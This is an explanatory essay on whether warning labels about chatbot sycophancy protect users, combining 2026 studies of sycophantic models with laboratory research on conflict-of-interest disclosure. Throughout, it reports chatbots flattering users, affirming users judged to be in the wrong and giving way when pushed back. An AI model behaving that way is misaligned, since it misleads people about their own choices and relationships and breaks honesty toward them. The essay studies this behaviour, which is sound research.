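# Why telling users a model is biased may not protect them

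## What disclosure is supposed to do, and what chatbot sycophancy is

Chatbots tend to agree with and flatter their users more than the facts warrant. Researchers call this sycophancy, and some legislators want companies to warn users about it with a label. Suppose a user describes a quarrel with a sister and asks who was right. A banner above the chat reads, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The chatbot replies that the user's reaction was understandable and that anyone would have felt hurt. The user has seen the banner but still has to decide whether to apologise.

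Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues put this wording in a warning label above a sycophantic chatbot in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026). They found that it lowered users' trust but didn't reliably change what they concluded about their own conflicts.

Disclosure, the idea behind such a banner, is much older than chatbots. It means telling the advisee, the party receiving advice, about the advisor's conflict of interest or bias. An advisor has a conflict of interest when a personal or commercial interest pulls the advice away from what would be best for the advisee. Examples include physicians who take payments from medical device makers and accounting firms that audit a company while selling it consulting services. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) observed in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies against conflicts of interest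 include disclosure, and that some consist only of disclosure. In principle, an advisee who knows about the conflict can discount the advice, which means giving it less weight or correcting it in the opposite direction, and an advisor who expects this has a reason to avoid the conflict.

The company that runs a chatbot has a commercial interest in users coming back, though the chatbot itself earns no commission. The banner above the chat about the quarrel describes the bias but doesn't mention the company's interest.

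### What has to happen for a disclosure to protect someone

Between the disclosure and a better decision lie several steps, and a failure at any of them can undo the rest.

1. The advisee notices the disclosure while it can still affect the decision.
2. The advisee understands it as a reason for caution. Some people take a disclosed payment as a sign of honesty or professional standing and trust the advisor more, as Loewenstein and colleagues point out.
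3. The advisee knows which way the bias runs and roughly how large it is. This takes a mental model of how advisors behave under such a conflict, and people who lack one may simply ignore the information.
4. The advisee corrects by the right amount. People tend to anchor on advice: they start from it and adjust too little, even when they know that it may be biased.
5. The advisee acts on the corrected judgement, which can be uncomfortable in front of the advisor.
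6. The advice itself gets no worse. Advisors may inflate it to offset the discounting they expect (strategic exaggeration), or feel freer to give biased advice because they have disclosed the bias (moral licensing).

An invented example shows how the last three steps interact. A used car is worth $8,000, and a mechanic who takes a share of the sale values it at $9,000. A buyer who doesn't know about the mechanic's share pays $1,000 too much. If the mechanic discloses it and the buyer takes $600 off the valuation, the overpayment falls to $400. But if the mechanic expects the discount and raises the valuation to $9,800, the buyer pays $9,200, which is worse than with no disclosure. Disclosure helps this buyer only if the discount it prompts is larger than the bias it adds. Too large a discount also does harm, since the buyer may walk away from a fair price.

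The direction and size of the bias are harder to judge with a chatbot. The mechanic's bias is upward for every buyer, but a sycophantic chatbot's bias is toward whatever the particular user already thinks, so correcting for it means moving away from one's own opinion. The word "may" in the banner also doesn't indicate how often the chatbot agrees with people who are wrong. And the user might be right about the quarrel, in which case the reply would probably have looked much the same.

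### How researchers judge whether a disclosure worked

Studies of disclosure measure two kinds of outcome. Perception measures record what users say about the advisor or model, such as how trustworthy or objective it seems. Influence measures record how the advice affects users' beliefs, intentions or choices. The distinction matters because a user can rate the chatbot as less objective because of the banner and still not apologise to the sister.

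A disclosure has no effect if people end up where they would have been without it, and it backfires if they end up worse off, as the car buyer did at $9,200. Telling these outcomes apart requires statistical analysis and a comparison group that received the same advice without the disclosure.

Preregistration means recording hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards. A standardised effect, written d or g, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual answers). Researchers usually call a value around 0.2 small. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. An interval that includes zero is compatible with no effect, but a wide one may also be compatible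 with a sizeable effect.

### What sycophancy is and where it comes from

Early research on sycophancy mostly tested whether models agreed with false statements, such as that Nice is the capital of France. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) broadened the concept to include what they call social sycophancy, which means affirming users' actions, perspectives and self-image. For example, if a user says "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", the model flatters the user even though it contradicts what they said.

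Agreement is often correct, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, counted only inappropriate agreement. This occurs when a model validates a claim, preference or self-assessment although the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

The standard explanation of sycophancy starts from training on human approval. Developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these preferences, and the developers then adjust the chatbot toward answers with a high predicted score. The procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when it makes a model more sycophantic. In their idealised version, the adjusted model gives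 answer y to prompt x with a probability proportional to

p(y | x) · e^(β · r(x, y)),

where p is the original probability, r the reward and β the strength of the adjustment. If agreeing with mistaken users earns more reward on average than correcting them, even a weak adjustment makes agreement more common. Take a model that agrees with a mistaken user half the time, and let every agreeing answer earn one unit more than every correction. With β = 1 the odds of agreement rise by a factor of e, about 2.7, and the rate goes from 50 to 73 percent.

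Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. Before any preference training, when the models had learned only from general text and example answers, they already showed at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at the preferences themselves and found only a weak taste for validation. In three large datasets, people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and the gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. One exception is relevant to the quarrel with the sister. Among votes on a public site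 where users compare chatbots, the gap reached 23 points for invalid claims about moral and interpersonal matters.

Approval training can amplify sycophancy, but it is probably not the only source and may not be the main one. Context also adds to it. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points across 14 models. Because the bias varies with the model, the user and the conversation, no company could state its size on a banner the way a mechanic can state the size of a commission.

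Companies also have some reason to leave sycophancy in place. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), participants chose among unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6 percent picked the sycophantic one. Participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) rated an objective chatbot 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most sycophantic version 4.47.

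### How sycophantic the leading models are

Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, with human respondents. In response to requests for advice and descriptions of questionable conduct, the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had ruled against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of them.

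That figure can be used to estimate how much users should discount a model's approval. If the model also affirmed, say, 90 percent of the people who were in the right, its approval should raise a user's estimate of being right from 50 percent to about 64 percent. Approval from a friend who affirmed the same share of people in the right, but only one in ten of those in the wrong, should raise it to 90 percent.

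The models of late 2026 are still sycophantic. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models in 390 scenarios about everyday matters, with a simulated user pressing each model over five messages. The share of conversations with a sycophantic failure ranged from 26 percent for Grok 4.6 to 64 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and five of the eight models failed in roughly half or more. About a third of the failures were severe. The rates are high partly because of how the scenarios were chosen. The researchers prepared two candidates for each scenario, and when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, failed on only one of them, they kept that one. Nearly all the failures came after the first reply, once the user had pushed back. An instruction to put accuracy first cut the rate from 27 to 3 percent for GPT-6 Astra and from 64 to 7 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash,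 but it also made replies colder, and more of them ignored what the user had shared.

Other tests rank models differently. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) reports that 17 models reversed their stance at rates from 5.3 to 55.7 percent. The model that reversed least often was Gemini 3 Flash, an earlier member of the line that did worst in *FIGS*. A percentage for how sycophantic a chatbot is would therefore mean little unless readers knew which test produced it.

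### What sycophantic advice does to people

Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. In the one closest to ordinary use, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it in eight rounds of live chat. Half talked to a model instructed to endorse their actions, and half to one that disapproved. Afterwards, the sycophantic group rated themselves more in the right than the other group did, by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale (95 percent confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26). Their willingness to apologise or repair the relationship was 0.49 points lower (0.22 to 0.75). With about 400 people in each group, these intervals imply standardised effects of roughly 0.6 and 0.25. The sycophantic group also trusted their model more and were more inclined to use it again.

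One of the other experiments included a simple disclosure. Participants read a reply to an imagined dilemma, and the researchers told some that a person had written it and others that an AI had. People who thought it came from an AI trusted it less. But Cheng and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how much the sycophantic reply changed their views of who was right or their willingness to make amends.

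These experiments have a weak comparison. They included no neutral chatbot and no group without a chat, so the 1.03 points measure the difference between people whom a model had endorsed and people whom a model had criticised. Some of that difference may come from the criticism. Cheng and colleagues explain the lack of a neutral chatbot by noting that readers often took "neutral" replies as approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and their co-authors did compare a sycophantic model with a neutral one, in a separate preregistered study of 1,099 people discussing conflicts. They found that the sycophantic model did not make participants blame the other person more after a single conversation.

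A larger challenge comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), which did include a group without a chatbot. Its 1,500 participants each faced ten of 30 decision tasks, such as how to invest a sum of money, how much to give to a stranger, or what a taxpayer owes. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either went straight to the decision or first chatted with a model (GPT-4o or GPT-5.2) for a few minutes. The model's advice was sycophantic, in that 62 percent of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning. Even so, chatting with it narrowed the gap between participants who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap's size without the chat. The researchers also surveyed 249 experts, 82 percent of whom had predicted that the gap would widen.

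Sycophancy still mattered. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the model to be more supportive, the favourable share rose to 77 percent and the chat barely narrowed the gap, though it did not widen it. This version was also much more slanted than the 102 other models the researchers tested, some as recent as September 2026, though all of those also raised more supporting than opposing considerations.

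Both sets of results can be right. A tax estimate has a correct answer, and a chatbot that favors the user's view can still supply useful facts about it. In a family quarrel, there are fewer facts to supply, and the chatbot has only the user's account. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may do more harm where a person's identity is at stake.

Their explanation for the narrowing is that regular users may expect a chatbot to take their side and discount its advice accordingly, even without a warning. If so, a warning would add little for them and might mainly help people who take the chatbot's agreement at face value. The evidence for this is indirect. Advice narrowed the gap more among participants who used AI tools at least weekly than among the rest, but frequent users may differ in many ways besides their experience with flattery.

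## The coin-jar and house-price experiments

Disclosure hurt the car buyer in the earlier example because the mechanic added more to the valuation than the buyer subtracted. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found the same pattern in a laboratory experiment with jars of coins. Much of the later research on whether disclosure backfires either repeats this experiment or tests where its result doesn't apply. Cain describes the full procedure, and a second experiment on house prices, in a dissertation of the same name.

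### Guessing the value of a jar

The 147 participants were undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University. Each acted throughout as either an advisor or an estimator, the study's word for the advisee. Estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars, each holding between $10.01 and $27.06. They saw each jar for about ten seconds, from about three feet away, while the experimenter walked across the room with it. Advisors could examine each jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. Each advisor wrote a suggested value on a form. The experimenter then shuffled the forms and gave one to each estimator, so no estimator knew whose advice they were reading.

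Estimators earned $5.00 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value. The payment fell in steps as the error grew, and a guess more than $5 off earned nothing. Advisors' pay depended on which of three conditions they were in:

- **Aligned interests.** Advisors earned more the more accurate the estimator was, and a note on the form told the estimator this.
- **Undisclosed conflict.** Advisors earned more the further the estimator guessed above the true value, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 too high. The estimator didn't know this.
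- **Disclosed conflict.** Advisors had the same incentive to push the guess up, but a note in large bold type under the advice informed the estimator of it.

Advisors also recorded their own best estimate of each jar's value and earned up to $2 for accuracy, so the researchers could compare what advisors wrote on the form with what they believed.

| Average per jar | Aligned interests | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
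|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's own estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Advisor's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisors with an undisclosed conflict suggested values $3.32 above their own estimates, compared with $7.10 above when the conflict was disclosed. Estimators also seem to have become more wary, since the distance between the advice and their guesses, in either direction, grew from $5.17 to $7.64. But this increase was not statistically significant. If disclosure had no effect, there would be an 11% chance of seeing a difference at least this large (p = 0.11), and researchers usually call a result significant when that chance is below 5%.

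Estimators earned about a fifth less with disclosure than without it, and advisors earned about a quarter more. Both differences were just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052 and 0.07).

### Inflation minus discount

The result is easier to follow as arithmetic. Inflation is the advice minus a fair value, the discount is the advice minus the guess, and the error is the guess minus the fair value. It follows that

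error = inflation − discount.

If guesses are already too high, disclosure makes them worse whenever it raises inflation by more than it raises the discount.

The choice of fair value matters here. The jars held $18.16 on average, but people tend to underestimate coins in a jar, and even advisors with no conflict put the average at only $15.62. Cain and his co-authors therefore used these advisors' estimates as a second benchmark, standing for what a well-informed and impartial person would think. Measured against $15.62, the group averages give:

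- undisclosed conflict: $4.54 − $3.35 = $1.19
- disclosed conflict: $8.54 − $6.02 = $2.52

Disclosure added $4.00 to the inflation but only $2.67 to the discount, so the average error grew by $1.33. (These discounts are smaller than the distances above because some estimators guessed higher than the advice.)

Compared with the true value, however, the average guess with disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly right. Individual estimators still did worse, as their typical error in either direction rose significantly, from $5.14 to $6.69. Some of the harm probably came from estimators not knowing how far to correct, so that some took off too much and others too little. Consistent with this, guesses were more scattered with disclosure, though not significantly.

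Cain acknowledges that because people tended to underestimate how much money was in the jars, inflated advice was often closer to the truth than honest advice. An estimator who sensibly discounted the inflated advice could therefore end up further from the right answer.

### Guessing the price of a house

The second experiment avoided this problem by using a task at which people were better calibrated. It became the main study in Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. The 261 participants worked on four houses near the university, which had sold for between $175,000 and $200,384. Estimators could study a photograph, a map and details such as the number of rooms for as long as they liked. Advisors also saw the tax assessment and the prices of comparable houses. Each estimator kept the same advisor for all four houses, so they could learn how far to trust that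 person. In the disclosed-conflict condition, advisors had to write out by hand that their pay depended on how high the estimate was.

Advice averaged about $204,000 when interests were aligned, whether or not advisors disclosed this. It rose to $236,138 with an undisclosed conflict and to $255,394 with a disclosed one. Against the actual sale prices, and counting advice as the estimators received it, the equation gives:

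- undisclosed conflict: $42,000 − $11,200 = $30,800
- disclosed conflict: $64,800 − $25,600 = $39,200

This time disclosure had the intended effect on the estimators. Their discount more than doubled, a significant increase that moved guesses in the right direction, but the advisors' extra inflation more than cancelled the larger discount. Estimators' earnings fell significantly, from $1.37 to $0.87 per house. The increases in the average guess (about $8,400) and in advisors' earnings were not significant.

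In both experiments, the researchers began revealing true values partway through. This didn't help estimators, who earned slightly less in the coin-jar rounds with feedback than in those without. But they had only two or three rounds to learn from the feedback, so longer experience might still help.

Advisors gave higher figures after disclosure, with a standardised effect of about 0.6 for the jars and 0.4 for the houses. Both effect estimates are imprecise because the conflict conditions had only about 20 advisors each in the first experiment and about 40 each in the second, and because some advisors exaggerated far more than others.

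### Why advisors inflated their advice further

Cain and his co-authors proposed two explanations, strategic exaggeration and moral licensing. Cain compares strategic exaggeration to yelling louder at an audience that is about to cover its ears.

Strategic exaggeration is puzzling at first, as Loewenstein and colleagues admit. If more biased advice pays better, a selfish advisor should already have given it before the disclosure. The payment rule in the coin-jar experiment may explain this. Advisors gained nothing more once the estimator's guess was over $5 too high, so they had a target. An advisor who thinks a jar is worth $17 can write $22 if they expect the estimator to accept the advice, but has to write $25 if they expect the estimator to take off $3. Many advisors may also have felt uneasy about exaggerating, in which case the disclosure could have eased their conscience.

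The two main experiments can't separate these explanations, since both predict that advisors will suggest higher values, so the 2011 paper included a study of each. In the first, according to Loewenstein and colleagues, many of the advisors who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased. A smaller group toned their advice down because they expected estimators to dismiss anything that looked too exaggerated, which the researchers called strategic restraint. The average effect of disclosure therefore depends on how many advisors respond in each way, and this could easily differ between settings.

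In the other study, participants judged it less unethical to mislead someone deliberately if a disclosure came first. This is good evidence that people accept disclosure as an excuse, but weaker evidence that the excuse caused the inflation in the main experiments, because these participants were judging behaviour rather than giving advice. It is even less clear whether a chatbot or its developer could respond to disclosure in either way.

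### Why estimators discounted too little

Estimators didn't know how large the bias was, so some error was unavoidable. But they also tended to err in one direction, by staying too close to the advice. The usual explanation is anchoring.

Anchoring occurs even with numbers that are obviously irrelevant. In a demonstration Cain describes, people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number and treated the result as a year. They then guessed the year Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe, which was 451. People whose digits were higher tended to guess later years. Numbers from an openly biased source have a similar effect. In a mock trial, one group of jurors heard a plaintiff ask for between $15 million and $50 million, and another heard a request for between $50 million and $150 million. The first group's median award was $15 million and the second's was $50 million, although the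 judge had told jurors that such requests were not evidence.

Cain and Moore also tested directly whether a warning weakens an anchor. They asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, and gave a suggested answer to each that was 50 percent too high or too low. They told some students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high answer, some that it came from someone who wanted a low one, and some that it was random. The rest got a vague warning that the suggestion's source "may have been trying to get you to answer one way or another".

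Students who saw high suggestions gave answers about 0.7 standard deviations above those of students who saw low ones. None of the warnings made a significant difference, including those that revealed the direction of the bias. With only about 14 students for each combination of suggestion and warning, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, the vague warning resembles a banner that tells users a chatbot "may" agree with them when they are wrong.

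### Do the results hold up?

In 2019, Sunita Sah repeated the house-price experiment and again found that advisors gave more biased advice when they disclosed their conflict. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists this as a successful direct replication of *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. Like the original researchers, Sah found little or no sign that disclosure raised estimators' guesses. Estimators were also no less accurate with disclosure, and they didn't discount the advice more. When Sah combined the two experiments, however, estimators had earned less with disclosure than without it. The evidence that disclosure makes advice more biased is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harms the people who receive the advice.

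*Biased Advice* (Robertson, 2010) repeated the estimators' side of the coin-jar experiment online, with 743 people from across the United States. They looked at photographs of jars and read the average advice from the original study, which they believed came from live advisors. Because this advice already included the extra inflation after disclosure, the experiment can't confirm that disclosure makes advisors worse, but it does confirm how people respond to such advice. Participants missed by $3.56 when advisors' interests were aligned with theirs, $4.85 with an undisclosed conflict and $6.49 with a disclosed one. The original figures were $3.41, $4.52 and $6.20.

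Robertson also added conditions that help explain why the disclosure failed. People given no advice missed by $9.76, so even heavily inflated advice was much better than none. A warning that leads people to ignore an advisor can therefore do more damage than the bias. Robertson argues that disclosure is more promising where advisors know little more than their clients, as may be true of brokers picking stocks, because ignoring the advice then does little harm.

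Telling people the size of the bias did not solve the problem either. One group read that advisors with this kind of pay suggested $7.68 more on average than advisors paid for accuracy. They could have corrected for the bias by subtracting this amount, and a few did, but the group's average error was $6.95, no better than with the ordinary disclosure. About 21 percent of this group did as well as a typical participant with an unbiased advisor, compared with 11 percent after the ordinary disclosure. But others took the figure as a reason to disregard the advice altogether and fell back on their own poor guesses.

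If anchoring is the cause, a warning should work better before the advice than after it. Robertson found almost no difference across all six jars. On the first jar alone, early disclosure cut the error from $5.63 to $4.57. That difference was significant, but Robertson examined the first jar separately only after seeing the overall result. People whose adviser had an undisclosed conflict received less inflated advice and missed that jar by $4.28.

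Disclosure can also make good advice less useful. When Robertson attached a conflict notice to unbiased advice, people's estimates were off by $4.77, compared with $3.56 when the same advice came with a notice that interests were aligned. The reassurance in the second notice may explain part of this gap. The risk is still relevant to a chatbot banner, because the banner stays on the screen even when the chatbot is right to agree with the user.

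### When advisees can walk away, punish or choose

The coin-jar estimators had to make a guess and had little to go on except the advice. *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (Church and Kuang, 2009) gave advisees more power. It paired 202 students as investors and advisors for a single round. The investor had to predict a hidden number between 1 and 100. The advisor knew the number was between 26 and 50, so the unbiased suggestion was 38. The advisor earned a bonus that rose with the investor's prediction, but only if the investor put money into the asset whose payoff depended on that prediction. In some conditions, the investor could also decide in advance to pay 10 points to fine the advisor 25 points for bad advice.

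| Average distance in points | No disclosure, no fine | Disclosure only | Fine only | Disclosure and fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice from the unbiased 38 | 20 | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| Prediction from the true number, 32 | 22 | 22 | 23 | 14 |

Disclosure on its own did not make advice more biased. The advice was slightly better, but not significantly. Church and Kuang suggest that advisors wanted to look honest so that investors would not withdraw, and 22 percent of investors did decline to invest after disclosure when no fine was available, compared with none without disclosure.

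Only the combination of disclosure and a possible fine clearly improved both the advice and the predictions. Investors in that condition were no better at discounting the advice. Their predictions followed the advice closely in all four conditions, and they did better mainly because the advice was better. Advisors also seem to have responded to more than the fine's effect on their profit. Under the study's payment rule, an advisor earned 8 extra points by raising the investor's prediction by 20 points. Only 15 percent of investors in the combined condition chose to use the fine, too few to make an exaggeration of that size unprofitable on average.

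In this experiment, an advisor was always fined if the investor had chosen the fine and suffered a loss from bad advice. Outside the laboratory, it is often hard to prove that advice was bad, let alone that a conflict of interest caused it, so real penalties may deter advisors less.

Experience and reputation might also protect advisees, but the evidence is mixed. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, a 2009 experiment by Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt suggests that people can learn how to respond to disclosure after many rounds of feedback. That would fit with the lack of improvement over two or three rounds in the original experiments. But *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) reports experiments in which advisors built up a record and advisees used it to choose among them. Reputation apparently kept the advisors' self-serving bias low until the researchers introduced disclosure.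 Advisors then began to give biased advice in a form that was difficult to detect.

Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, found that deceptive advice and mistrust were both as common with disclosure as without it. They also asked advisors how they expected people to react. Advisors didn't expect a strong reaction, so they had little reason to exaggerate strategically. They didn't consider deception more acceptable after disclosure either, so there was no sign of moral licensing. The theory would predict no extra inflation without these two mechanisms, but it doesn't explain why they were missing here.

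Professional norms may be part of the explanation. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure can reduce or increase bias, depending on whether advisors think the setting calls for putting clients or themselves first. Students in an anonymous game about coins have little reason to think they should put clients first.

### What the laboratory left out

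The advisors in these experiments were students with no professional training, licence or lasting relationship to protect. They also knew when they were exaggerating. As Cain points out, much of the bias that conflicts of interest cause in practice is unintentional, and people who think of it as deliberate corruption may underestimate it. The coin-jar data contain a faint hint of self-deception. The conflicted advisors' own estimates were more than a dollar higher than other advisors', even though they earned more for being accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

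Disclosure may not work better in the real world than in these experiments. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the experiments favourable to disclosure are often the unrealistic ones, and that disclosure works best in the laboratory when the design makes it unusually obvious that the advisor is lying. A patient who learns that a doctor takes money from a drug company can't be sure the doctor is lying, and the doctor may sincerely believe in the drug.

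The original researchers never concluded that disclosure is always harmful. Cain expects it to help people who know how much to discount biased advice, such as institutional investors who repeatedly deal with the same kinds of advisors. Home buyers and patients rarely have that experience, and many never find out whether the advice was good. A press release for the 2011 paper, *A study of house prices* (2010), quotes the researchers as saying that the benefits of disclosure "may outweigh the risks" if people can understand it and nobody treats it as a substitute for removing the conflict of interest. In the 2011 paper, the researchers also found one remedy, presenting unbiased advice alongside the biased advice.

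The experiments also left out social pressure. Estimators wrote their guesses on a form and never had to tell an advisor in person that they didn't believe the advice.

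## The die-roll experiments: less trust, more compliance

*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) brought that social pressure into the experiment. Advisees, called choosers, made a decision while the advisor watched. In most of the experiments, choosers had all the information the advisor had, so they could see for themselves when advice was bad. Disclosure made them trust the advice less but follow it more. The researchers call this the burden of disclosure, because disclosure puts extra pressure on the people it should protect.

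### Choosing a lottery in front of the advisor

For the first experiment, the researchers parked a truck in Pittsburgh and recruited 240 members of the public, half as advisors and half as choosers. Each chooser picked one of two lotteries, then rolled a die for one of its six small prizes. The better lottery included a $20 Amazon voucher, while the worse one offered nothing worth more than $5. In a pilot group of 49 people, 98 percent preferred the better lottery.

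Advisors wrote a recommendation and their reasons on a form before meeting the chooser, a stranger. They then handed over the form and watched the chooser decide. In 27 pairs, the advisor got a die-roll whatever the chooser picked. In the other 93, the advisor got one only if the chooser took the worse lottery. Of these 93 advisors, 41 had to disclose this on the form and 52 were told not to mention it.

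Two of the 27 choosers whose advisor had no conflict took the worse lottery. When the advisor had a conflict, 42 percent took it if the conflict was undisclosed and 76 percent if it was disclosed. Among choosers whose conflicted advisor had recommended the worse lottery, the figures were 53 percent without disclosure and 81 percent with it.

The comparison of 42 with 76 percent is cleaner because it includes everyone the researchers assigned at random. Apart from chance, only the disclosure and its consequences can explain the difference. The other comparison leaves out pairs whose advisor recommended the better lottery, a choice advisors made after the random assignment. With disclosure, 88 percent of advisors recommended the worse lottery, compared with 77 percent without it. That difference was not statistically significant, but the advisors left in the two groups may no longer be alike.

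The cleaner comparison combines two effects, since disclosure may have changed both the advice and how choosers responded to it. The group sizes allow a rough estimate of each. If choosers had responded to each recommendation as they did without disclosure, the change in recommendations would have raised the share taking the worse lottery from 42 to only about 47 percent, so most of the increase came from choosers responding differently.

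### What choosers felt

After deciding, choosers privately rated their agreement with several statements. These are the averages for all 93 choosers with a conflicted advisor:

| Rating from 1 to 5 | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|
| My advisor put my interests first (trust) | 3.33 | 2.98 |
| I wanted to help my advisor by following the advice | 3.02 | 3.46 |
| Turning down the advice was or would be uncomfortable | 2.44 | 3.17 |
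| I am pleased with my choice | 3.80 | 3.45 |

The fall in trust was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), though it was significant among choosers advised to take the worse lottery and clearer in some of the later experiments. The rise in discomfort was the largest change. Choosers rated advisors who disclosed as no more honest than the others, so they don't seem to have been rewarding candour. They were also less pleased with their choice, which suggests they didn't enjoy being generous.

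Distrust made sense here, but disclosure can also lower trust in advisors who deserve it. *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) found that disclosure lowered trust even when the advice was good and advisees had enough information to see that.

The advisors' own choices are weak evidence of moral licensing. When a chooser took the worse lottery, the advisor could pick either lottery for themselves. Among advisors who had disclosed their conflict, 62 percent picked the better one, compared with 33 percent of those who had hidden it. Sah and colleagues suggest that advisors who hid their conflict took the worse lottery to persuade themselves that they hadn't misled anyone. A second experiment found a smaller, non-significant difference in the same direction.

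When the prizes are chocolate bars and small vouchers, people lose little by being polite. The second experiment therefore raised the top prize to $50, and disclosure still increased the share taking the worse lottery from 30 to 75 percent. In another experiment, only the advisor knew one of the prizes in each lottery, much as a professional knows more than a client, and disclosure raised the share from 55 to 82 percent. These stakes are still far smaller than those of a decision about a pension or an operation.

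### Two kinds of pressure

Sah and colleagues attribute the extra compliance to what they call the panhandler effect, the advisee's wish to satisfy the advisor's interest once both openly know about it. The advisor means "I gain if you choose this", but the advisee may hear "please choose this, because I gain". Refusing the advice then also means refusing a favour. Similarly, people often give money to a beggar who asks them directly, even if they would rather have crossed the street to avoid being asked.

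The same three researchers later described a second pressure, insinuation anxiety, the fear that a refusal will look like an accusation. Suppose a doctor recommends a clinical trial, but the patient would rather stay on the current drug. Normally the patient could have many reasons for refusing, but if the doctor has just disclosed a referral fee, saying no may suggest that the patient thinks the fee has influenced the doctor. The patient might agree just to avoid giving offence, even without caring whether the doctor earns the fee.

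To tell the two pressures apart, the researchers had 785 people imagine being a patient and listen to a recorded doctor recommending a procedure, then asked about each pressure separately. When the doctor disclosed a financial interest, participants worried more that refusing would make him think they saw him as biased. Their average rating rose from 2.28 to 2.73 out of 5. But their wish to help him by following the advice fell from 3.10 to 2.70. Since the two feelings moved in opposite directions, they are probably distinct. Worry rose about as much when participants knew the law required the disclosure.

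Which pressure is stronger probably depends on the setting. In the die-roll experiments, the advice was so plainly self-serving that refusing it would hardly have implied any further accusation. Patients expect a doctor to put them first, so they have more reason to fear that refusing will cause offence and less reason to think the doctor is asking for a favour.

The participants who imagined being patients also said that disclosure would make them less likely to follow the advice, as it is meant to. The researchers suspected that people underestimate how awkward a real refusal feels, so they ran another experiment on a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island. A man working for them asked 253 passengers to fill in a short survey, then offered them a choice between $5 in cash and a draw worth $4.72 on average. When he gave no advice, 8 percent chose the draw. When he recommended it, 20 percent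 did, and when he also mentioned that he would get a small bonus, 42 percent did. Mentioning a risk instead of the bonus had no such effect (17 percent).

The ferry experiment doesn't show which pressure was responsible. Passengers reported feeling slightly more of both pressures after the disclosure, but neither increase was significant. The extra compliance also came almost entirely from women. The share of women choosing the recommended draw rose from 15 percent without disclosure to 47 percent with it, while the share of men went from 32 to 29 percent. The researchers had not predicted this difference, and the same man gave all the advice, so the difference may not appear with other advisors.

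### Four changes that weakened the pressure

If the pressure comes from facing the advisor, it should ease when the advisor is less involved in the disclosure or the decision. Sah and colleagues tested four such changes in three further die-roll experiments, with 674 people in total.

| Percentage taking the worse lottery | All choosers | Those advised to take it |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside source** | | |
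| Advisor discloses the conflict | 75 | 84 |
| Written note discloses it | 53 | 52 |
| **No common knowledge** | | |
| Advisor discloses the conflict | 77 | 92 |
| Note discloses it, and the advisor knows | 60 | 72 |
| Note discloses it, and the advisor doesn't know | 43 | 47 |
| **Chance to change one's mind** | | |
| Disclosure, first choice in front of the advisor | 71 | 88 |
| Disclosure, final choice after the advisor leaves | 41 | 50 |
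| **Private decision** | | |
| Disclosure | 42 | 59 |
| No disclosure | 12 | 15 |

The note told choosers how the advisor's reward worked and asked them not to bring it up. They trusted the advice about as little as choosers whose advisor disclosed in person, but they felt less pressure to follow it. The comparison is also the best evidence against generosity as the explanation, because both groups knew that the advisor would get nothing if they took the better lottery, yet more people gave in when the advisor disclosed the conflict. The request not to mention the conflict could have made choosers think they should ignore the advice, but then they would probably have trusted it less too.

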